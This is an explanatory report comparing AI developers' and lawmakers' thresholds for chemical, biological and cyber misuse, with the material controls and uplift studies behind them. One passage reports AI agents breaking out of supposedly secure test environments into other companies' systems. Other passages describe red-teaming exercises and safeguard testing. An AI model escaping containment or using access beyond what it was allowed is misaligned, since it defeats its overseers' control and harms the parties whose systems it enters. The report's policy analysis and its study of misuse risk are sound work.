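# AI misuse thresholds for chemical, biological and cyber harm, and the existing controls on dangerous substances

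## Controlling materials and controlling models

AI misuse thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must protect its model more strongly. Developers of the most capable models test how much each new model could help someone cause serious harm with chemicals, pathogens or cyberattacks. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer adds protections, such as filters that block certain answers, before releasing it. Most of these thresholds are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the practice into law.

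To address the same dangers, governments have for decades licensed, inspected and restricted the physical things a weapon requires: toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), disease-causing organisms, and certain laboratory equipment. The major American and European suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening their customers' orders in 2009, according to Harris's *Dual-Use Threats*, a chapter on biological technology for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. An AI model is a new kind of object for such controls because it supplies advice rather than materials.

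### Why governments controlled materials

A person who wants to cause large-scale harm generally needs knowledge, materials, practical skill and a means of delivery. Lacking any one of these stops the attempt, so a government can protect the public without controlling all four. For chemical and biological weapons, governments put most of their effort into controlling materials. Knowledge was a poor target because most of the relevant science was already in libraries and had valuable peaceful uses.

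In the United States this was a deliberate choice. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces it to the Cold War, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful research from American universities. A 1982 study concluded that, for most university research, the benefits of openness outweighed that danger. President Reagan accordingly directed in 1985 that fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government use classification where national security required control. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive. The government can classify information about nuclear weapons that it neither owns nor funded, but there is no equivalent rule for biology.

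The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, led Congress to tighten the rules on materials. Together, two new laws required laboratories that hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous, to register with the government, and the people who work with them to undergo background checks. Neither law set rules for publishing results.

Ten years later, a dispute over bird flu research showed how little power the government had to restrict knowledge. In December 2011, a federal advisory board that had reviewed two papers on influenza viruses with enhanced transmission unanimously recommended that the journals leave out parts of the methods. The government could not compel the journals to do so. In March 2012, after receiving more information about the research, the board voted to recommend publishing revised versions of both papers.

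### What changes when advice comes on demand

Public science was a tolerable risk partly because published papers are hard to use without training. They leave out much that specialists take for granted, and a reader who gets stuck cannot ask them questions. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this point central to its case. It argues that the internet is full of contradictory information and that no website can help a person in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A sufficiently capable model could sort reliable information from unreliable and help with the user's particular difficulty. It might also pass on some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

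If that is right, a model affects two of the four requirements, by making knowledge easier to use and possibly replacing some practical skill. It does not make the materials easier to get, although Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory supplies have already weakened what it calls a "passive" defence. Other experts put more weight on the remaining barriers, pointing out that a novice must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand.

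Developers began to act on this concern in 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published that July, describes more than 150 hours of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), in which biosecurity experts probed one of the company's models for harmful information. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though in most areas it seldom did. Anthropic judged the added danger to be small at the time but growing fast enough to become real within two or three years. It kept the details private, so outsiders could not check that forecast. In the same week, AI companies made commitments at the White House that included testing their models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks.

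Companies that tested their models also needed to decide how to respond to a bad result. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic compared the problem to making cars as if each new model might develop a dangerous power, such as the ability to reach supersonic speed. The manufacturer would need to check for new powers often and decide beforehand how to respond. Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy loosely followed the US biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Each AI safety level likewise required stricter measures than the one below, and the company promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if its safety work fell behind.

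Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with laboratories has a weakness. Biosafety levels classify organisms that scientists have studied, whereas the higher AI levels had to describe systems that nobody had yet built. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in December, and its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls its own risk levels speculative. The idea still spread, and twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025.

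### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

The central term in these frameworks is *uplift*, which means how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI model than without it. As a harmless example, suppose twenty novice cooks try to make a soufflé. All of them have a cookbook and the internet, and ten also have a tutor who answers questions as they work. If two cooks succeed without the tutor and six succeed with one, the tutor's uplift is four extra successes in ten. No cook can attempt a first soufflé both with and without the tutor, so the experiment compares two groups instead of comparing each cook with themselves. This kind of experiment is called an *uplift study*.

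The uplift depends on the user's existing skill. A professional chef would gain little from the tutor, and a person who has never switched on an oven may not know what to ask. In biology, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), people with some university training may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A single uplift figure for a model therefore means little unless the researchers say whom they tested.

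It also means little without a *baseline*, which is what the person is assumed to have without the model. For the cooks it was a cookbook and the internet, and for the first company frameworks it was textbooks and search engines. It is harder to decide whether the baseline should also include older AI models, and the choice can determine whether a new model looks dangerous. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, every step may look small while the total grows large. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns of this "shifting goalpost". Fixing the baseline at a past year avoids the problem, but the comparison grows less realistic as the resources open to everyone improve. Anthropic's 2023 policy left other companies' language models out of the baseline, on the ground that one company's dangerous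 model should not excuse another's. That rule is sensible for preventing a race to the bottom, but the resulting figure is a better guide to responsibility than to how much difference one more release makes.

The second question is about *marginal risk*: the risk a model adds, given all other tools and all controls in force. Uplift and marginal risk can differ. A model may greatly improve a person's written plan but add little danger if that person cannot obtain the materials, while even a modest uplift matters a great deal if advice was the only thing missing. Researchers who try to quantify the danger therefore estimate the existing risk and the model's effect on it separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk posed by attackers who use little or no AI, then asks experts how much a model would change it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026)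 applies the same division to cyber and biological harm.

Developers, however, mostly set limits on ability rather than risk. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum defends this choice as a compromise. It argues that limiting risk itself would be better, but estimates of risk are too uncertain to apply reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Ability is easier to assess than risk and a better indicator of danger than computing power. By 2025 the Forum's member companies had converged on roughly the same concern in biology, which was significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, but they had not agreed on how much help counts as "significant". The Forum also cautions that information alone may not overcome the practical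 obstacles to making a weapon. A model that crosses the threshold therefore gives its developer a reason to investigate further or add protections, but does not show that an attack has become likely.

*Safeguards* are measures applied to the model: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Material controls* are laws and checks on physical items, such as chemicals, pathogens, DNA and laboratory equipment.

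### Physical and cyber harm

Material controls work because chemicals and pathogens are physical. An official can license the factory that makes a chemical and compare its records with its stock. A supplier can screen a customer before shipping an order. These checks apply whether the buyer learned what to order from a textbook or an AI model, which is the main reason to think that better advice need not lead to more attacks.

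Counting stocks works better for chemicals than for organisms. A quantity of a chemical stays the same or shrinks with use, so an inspector can learn something from a missing amount. Bacteria and viruses reproduce, as Harris points out, and a small sample can later become a large supply. Many also occur in nature, although obtaining them there takes technical skill. Counting stocks is therefore a weak control in biology, and much depends on rules about who may hold a pathogen and how they must secure it.

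A cyberattack requires a computer, a network connection and software, which hundreds of millions of people have for ordinary reasons, and the network delivers the attack. None of these is a controlled substance, so the attacker faces no licence or customs check. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, from the same collection as Harris's chapter, ranks nuclear, biological and information technology from most to least governable, with information technology last.

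Lack of skill has held back many would-be cyberattackers. OpenAI's 2023 framework describes the ability to execute a cyberattack as scarce and generally learned from experience. A capable model might replace that ability, and it can also do much of the work itself, since the whole task takes place on computers. In chemistry and biology, somebody must still handle the materials or have access to machines that do. The same level of AI help may therefore remove the main obstacle to a cyberattack but only one of several obstacles to a chemical or biological attack. AI also helps cyber defenders, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it before attackers exploit it.

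### The state of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the broadest published assessment and covers evidence published before December 2025. It concluded that AI systems can supply detailed information relevant to chemical and biological weapons and match or beat experts on many tests of such knowledge. It left open how much this raises the danger, because nobody knows how well material barriers still prevent attacks. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The evidence of use was much stronger for cyberattacks. Criminals and state-sponsored groups were already using AI, though its effect on the overall number and severity of attacks was uncertain.

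One part of that assessment is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of supposedly secure test environments and into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. The evidence on biology has changed less. Chan and colleagues reviewed the research in September 2026 and found that AI help mainly improves performance on digital tasks, while hands-on laboratory work remains a substantial barrier. People do try to misuse the models. That same month, Anthropic reported stopping attempts at cyberattacks and at research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). Such attempts are evidence of intent, but they give little indication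 of whether the people involved could have succeeded.

Part of the uncertainty is deliberate. A realistic experiment on weapons development could spread dangerous knowledge, or breach national security law and the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills, developers withhold some results, and governments classify much of what they know. The account that follows uses only laws, policies and published results, because technical detail about causing harm or evading controls could help an attacker, and readers do not need it to judge whether the controls work.

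## How developers and laws define the thresholds

By May 2025, six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published thresholds for biological weapons. These were largely variations on a shared concern that a model could help non-experts "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", as the Frontier Model Forum puts it. The Forum compares this help with what other available resources provide.

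To turn that concern into a rule, a developer has to specify whom the model might help, what kind of help counts, what baseline to use, how severe the harm would have to be, and what to do once a model crosses the threshold. The developers agree fairly closely on the first of these and much less on the others.

### Four company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has one threshold for known kinds of weapon, which the company calls "non-novel", and another for new kinds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical" level and a lower "tracked" level, added in April, for harm that would be significant but not severe. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from three chemical and biological outcomes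 that Meta wants to prevent. Meta rates a model by how much it would contribute to any of them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the four texts and may soon be replaced. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still rates a new model under the framework.

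| Threshold | Who gains | Kind of help | Baseline | Severity | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons | None stated | "Catastrophic damages"; no figure | Safeguards at least as strong as the company's present ones |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team | Replacing a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Safeguards of the same strength over more topics; advice to policymakers |
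| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release; security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or fully automated production of a biological one | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths | A halt to development until the company has set safeguard standards |
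| Google, tracked | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's test scenarios | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe"; no figure | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release |
| Google, critical | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's test scenarios | No generative AI | "Severe"; no figure | The same review, a written safety case and stronger protection of the weights |
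| Meta, known weapons | Low- and moderate-skill groups for medium-impact weapons; high-skill groups for high-impact ones | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Large-scale and devastating; no figure | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" |
| Meta, novel weapons | High-skill groups with extensive resources | Faster development of a new biological weapon | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Large-scale and devastating; no figure | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" |

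"Novice" is a slightly misleading word for the people in the table, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is describing somebody with no scientific training. OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft's 2025 framework, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, treated the two groups separately. It rated a model High if the model gave meaningful help with a known weapon to a person with a scientific education, and Critical if the model significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. Google sorts people by resources instead of education.

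Developers' thresholds differ in the kind of help a model must provide, which could decide a close case. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could help novices create a known threat. Amazon's 2025 threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so a model that helped with production but not with use would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. Meta's 2025 scenario involved small groups gaining the "scientific and operational" capabilities for complex chemical and biological work. The current version mentions only scientific capabilities, which lowers the threshold in this respect because a model can supply them more easily.

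Most of the baselines leave out recent AI. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and Google and Meta exclude generative or general-purpose AI. These exclusions avoid the "shifting goalpost" described earlier, but the comparison then can't measure how much a new release adds to what existing models already provide. Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or tools", which could include a rival's model.

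Only OpenAI gives a general figure for severity. Google has moved from a pure test of ability towards an estimate of risk. In its February 2025 text, the test was whether a model could significantly assist a person with few resources, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. In the current text, the test is whether uplift would result in additional "expected harm at severe scale", which depends on how likely an attack is to succeed as well as how bad it would be.

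The companies' thresholds also differ in which weapons they cover. Google's still include radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds did too, but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons, as do Meta's. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research.

Under all four frameworks, a developer may release a model that has crossed a threshold once the company itself judges the safeguards sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. At Google, an internal governance body reviews the safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

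### Anthropic's non-novel and novel thresholds

Anthropic sets its non-novel threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The current version gives no baseline for this threshold, but the 2025 version did. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

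Another change replaced an "or" with an "and". The 2025 threshold covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, while the current one covers help with making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it. Read literally, this is a higher bar, because the model must help somebody get all the way to using the weapon. A cautious company might treat the two versions alike, but one that wanted to avoid applying the threshold could more easily justify doing so under the current wording.

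The novel threshold concerns a different obstacle. Anthropic believes that the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons is a shortage of people with the necessary expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for those people, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of them. Four footnotes supply most of the detail:

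- The weapons of concern are, in particular, those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".
- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. Anthropic says it has in mind the sorts of teams that would be realistic.
- The specialists whom the team would otherwise need might number in the hundreds.
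- "Otherwise" means, for example, a world in which the team had access only to the best AI models of 2023.

The footnote's comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions of people, sets a very high bar for severity. Biological weapons are more likely to meet it than chemical ones, because an infection can spread from person to person across the world, while a toxic chemical harms only the people exposed to it. OpenAI similarly gives priority to biological tests, and uses them as the indicator for chemical weapons too, because biological threats could be more severe. A chemical attack that killed several thousand people would be a disaster, but it would fall far short of Anthropic's comparison. The words "in particular" allow Anthropic to count such an attack but do not require it to.

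The baseline footnote guards against a shifting standard in the same way, although the team it describes already had some AI help. That help probably made little difference, since Anthropic judged at the time that its 2023 models added little danger.

Anthropic has also changed which actors its higher threshold describes. The version introduced in March 2025 concerned "moderately resourced state programs" with their own expert teams. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and it now describes a team that lacks such an expert, so it could apply to a well-funded private group.

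Anthropic plans a weaker response to the novel threshold than it recommends for developers in general. It recommends that any developer crossing this threshold make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably, or to cause catastrophe with stolen weights. It says this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans protections "at least as strong" as those it already uses for the non-novel threshold, extended to more topics. It will also identify the most concerning threats and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early.

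### From safety levels to separate plans

The original policy promised a pause, so it had no such gap between advice and commitment. Anthropic began to loosen the system of safety levels in October 2024. From then on, a "level" meant a set of safeguards instead of a class of model, and separate capability thresholds determined which set each model needed. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Its staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

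In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It activated its third level of safeguards that May. The fourth and fifth levels, meant for the most dangerous models, remained largely undefined.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, stopped trying to define a fixed list of controls for future models, because Anthropic now considers such a list too rigid. Instead, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk, and which attackers that argument should cover. Anthropic still uses "AI Safety Level 3" as a name for its current protections. The policy also separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from the recommendations it thinks the whole industry should follow.

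Anthropic gave three reasons for the split. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Governments had moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And the strictest measures might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND says its fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

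These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The strength of this argument depends on how much a pause would influence rivals and governments. Nobody has tested that, and Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen. The company's own experience also provides evidence on the other side, since it says its old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content by making them a condition of release. Many of its current safety goals are public targets against which it will grade itself, and it states that they are not hard commitments.

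Anthropic still promises to delay development or release if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have shown strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those able to automate AI research to a specified degree, so a model could cross the novel weapons threshold without triggering either. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

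The company now offers more disclosure in place of the old commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that sets out the threats, the safeguards and its reasons for continuing. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, although the trust that helps govern the company can also ask for a review.

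### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have turned part of this voluntary system into regulation. Anthropic notes that all three call on developers of frontier models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model must contribute by providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing them. The Act excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source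 other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, and must then comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The Act does not prohibit the release of a model that crosses a threshold, and a developer with weak thresholds can comply by describing them accurately and following them.

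In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that went further than California's law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of causing 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act drops the bar on release and largely follows California's law, including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, less time than California allows, and takes effect in January 2027.

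The EU Code, published in July 2025, sets no threshold number of deaths for chemical or biological attacks. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose a "systemic risk". A developer that signs the Code must define its own measurable tiers of risk, assess its models against them and report to the EU's AI Office. It may release a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable. This obligation is stronger than California's, but the developer still sets the thresholds and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed them.

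A company's legal and voluntary definitions can differ greatly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as systemic. This definition is narrower than California's, which includes serious injuries, but its figures are far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Despite the lower figures, OpenAI kept almost the same thresholds of ability. The upper two of its three legal tiers for weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline. The lowest tier describes models that give minimal advantage over public information, or only minor help to experts.

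### Material controls in the texts

The chemical and biological thresholds in the four company frameworks do not mention the laws on toxic chemicals, the rules on select agents or the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI does consider such obstacles for nuclear weapons. It explains that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are significant physical barriers, and that the law controls both information and equipment. It gives no similar account for chemicals or pathogens, although many of them are also legally controlled.

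The texts treat acquiring materials as a step in an attack that a model might help with. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons include a stage on acquisition, and one of Meta's scenarios involves a skilled group procuring a dangerous agent. The definition of weapons risk in OpenAI's governance framework includes lowering the barriers to the "acquisition" of weapons or materials. These passages do not cover how often a licence check or a supplier's refusal would stop an attacker from obtaining materials, whatever advice the attacker had received.

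Google's wording leaves the most room to consider existing controls on dangerous substances. An estimate of expected harm should fall if the law makes an attack less likely to succeed, and Google also lets its reviewers consider how often related events have happened in the past. However, it does not tell them to examine controls on materials. California's definition, which depends on a model contributing to actual deaths or damage, could allow for the same considerations but does not mention them either. The Frontier Model Forum gives the clearest statement, advising developers to consider the whole supply chain behind a threat, including protections that have nothing to do with AI.

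The developers have a reasonable case for leaving material controls out of a capability threshold. They cannot inspect the world's chemical suppliers, and controls vary between countries while the same model is available in most of them. A threshold that assumed good controls would fail without warning wherever the controls were poor. But the developers do not make this argument in their frameworks or state what they assume about the controls.

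### How much help is "significant"?

Almost every threshold depends on an imprecise word. The help a model gives must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", or, for Meta, the model must "substantially" contribute. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* illustrates the problem with OpenAI's High level, which concerns a model that enables novices to create known threats. OpenAI does not say whether this means 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 novices who wanted to make a weapon, that is the difference between one success and 10,000. Two companies could therefore get the same result from testing the same model and reach opposite conclusions, while both followed their published rules.

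The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must exercise judgement about how much uplift is acceptable, that this subjectivity makes companies harder to compare, and that an agreed definition might be useful. Google's latest wording drops "significantly" but relies on "severe", which raises the same difficulty. The laws have this weakness too. SB 53 gives an exact number of victims but is vague about what it means for a model to contribute "materially" to their deaths.

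Developers mainly reply that the science does not yet support a more precise definition. Anthropic reports that its capability levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Longer studies have not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A numerical threshold would be of limited use if nobody could measure a model well enough to tell whether it exceeded the threshold.

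Anthropic and OpenAI therefore apply the thresholds cautiously. If Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has crossed a line, it adds the safeguards anyway. OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This addresses the worry that a company will exploit a vague word to avoid acting, but it does not help outsiders compare companies. Anthropic also admits that its own uncertainty is a weak basis for asking others to act. It suggests that independent bodies, and eventually governments, should decide whether a developer's argument is good enough, so that at least the company releasing the product would not be the one interpreting "significant".

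Precaution is also much less disruptive at the lower thresholds, where it means adding filters to a model that may not need them. At the Critical level, OpenAI's written policy is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security requirements and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

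## How chemical and biological uplift is measured

Developers and researchers cannot have people try to make a weapon, so their tests of uplift range from exam questions that a computer can mark to trials in which people spend weeks at a laboratory bench. The cheaper tests are generally less like what the thresholds describe, which is a person making and using a weapon.

### Question sets

Question sets test what a model knows. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems that arise in specialised laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists working within their own areas of expertise answered 22.1% correctly.

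Both scores look low partly because the marking is harsh. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this test and several like it. Each question listed four to ten statements, and the answer had to identify all the true ones. Someone guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen.

A developer can repeat such a test cheaply on every new model, but no novice takes part in it. Specialists write the questions in technical language, so a high score means that the model could help someone who knows what to ask, but it may overstate the help a novice would get. The test can also understate a model's usefulness, because the model usually gets one attempt at each question, whereas a real user could question it for hours and compare its answers with another model's. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly,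 the test can no longer measure improvement.

### Expert probing

Expert probing is red teaming by specialists, who can follow up on an answer or spot one that reads well but would fail in practice. Its weakness is that nobody works without the model for comparison. Experts also bring knowledge that novices lack, so the conversation may overstate what a novice would gain. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value this testing for discovering dangerous abilities. They argue that it cannot by itself establish that a model systematically improves people's performance.

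These tests are often small as well. In a 2025 biological test by Amazon, which Gupta and colleagues include in their survey, three specialists scored a model's answers to 120 prompts.

Developers have to rely mostly on expert judgement for novel weapons, because it takes a specialist to tell whether an unfamiliar idea would work. Anthropic has teams of experts carry out research exercises with its models, and graders then score the teams' reports.

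### Computer-based tasks

Some tests give the model a task instead of questions, such as analysing data, writing code or designing an experiment. Models do well on these tests. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on one set of tasks outperformed the median human expert. But those agents worked alone, and the thresholds mostly concern people who use a model.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave computer-based tasks to 57 biology novices. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with AI or without. Everyone could search the internet, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The AI models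 were from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a large improvement of about three and a half times. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

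On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to them.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25.3% and models working alone scored 49.2%. The participants often checked the models' answers or hesitated between them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some trusted the models too little. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

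AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets of tasks, where people without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed the need to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others. It still suggests that some of the uplift in the other sets came from AI helping people find the right source quickly.

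### Trials of attack planning

In early trials, people wrote plans, which specialists then rated. RAND compared plans from 15 teams, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in the plans' viability. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant.

The Threshold Exceedance Criteria study, published in July 2026, was much larger, with 527 participants. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model, and 67 specialists rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The study's criteria are conditions, set in advance, for concluding that a model makes a material difference.

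Participants counted as non-experts in chemistry, biology or radiological science if they had completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree in the field. The nuclear trial had no minimum and allowed at most two courses. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they could not act on a model's advice, and trained people because they might not need it. This leaves out some of the people developers worry about, such as a chemistry graduate, who could fit Anthropic's non-novel threshold but would be too qualified for the chemical trial.

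The trial's baseline was internet access through a traditional search engine, with no AI model. Amazon's own threshold could count rival models as part of the baseline. Because the trial left them out, it measured what AI adds to a search engine, which may be more than this model added to the AI already available.

In each field, one group wrote plans with the model and another wrote them without it. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and used it to revise them on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. However, no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra four hours.

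The specialists scored each stage of a plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Uplift counted as "material" if at least one of these measures met three conditions:

- The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, testing many measures would give chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm.
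- The difference was at least 10% of the measure's range, which means ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%.
- Both of these held for creating plans and for revising them.

Only the radiological trial met the rule.

| Field | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material, with the model | Historical rate used as the bar |
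|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The table's last two columns cover a separate criterion, whether plans made with the model were reliable. Gupta and colleagues based the threshold for each kind of weapon on known past plots or thefts, so the thresholds differ greatly. The radiological plans reached 23%, which was well above their threshold but would have failed in chemistry or biology. This criterion describes the quality of the plans and does not measure uplift, because it involves no comparison with people who lacked the model.

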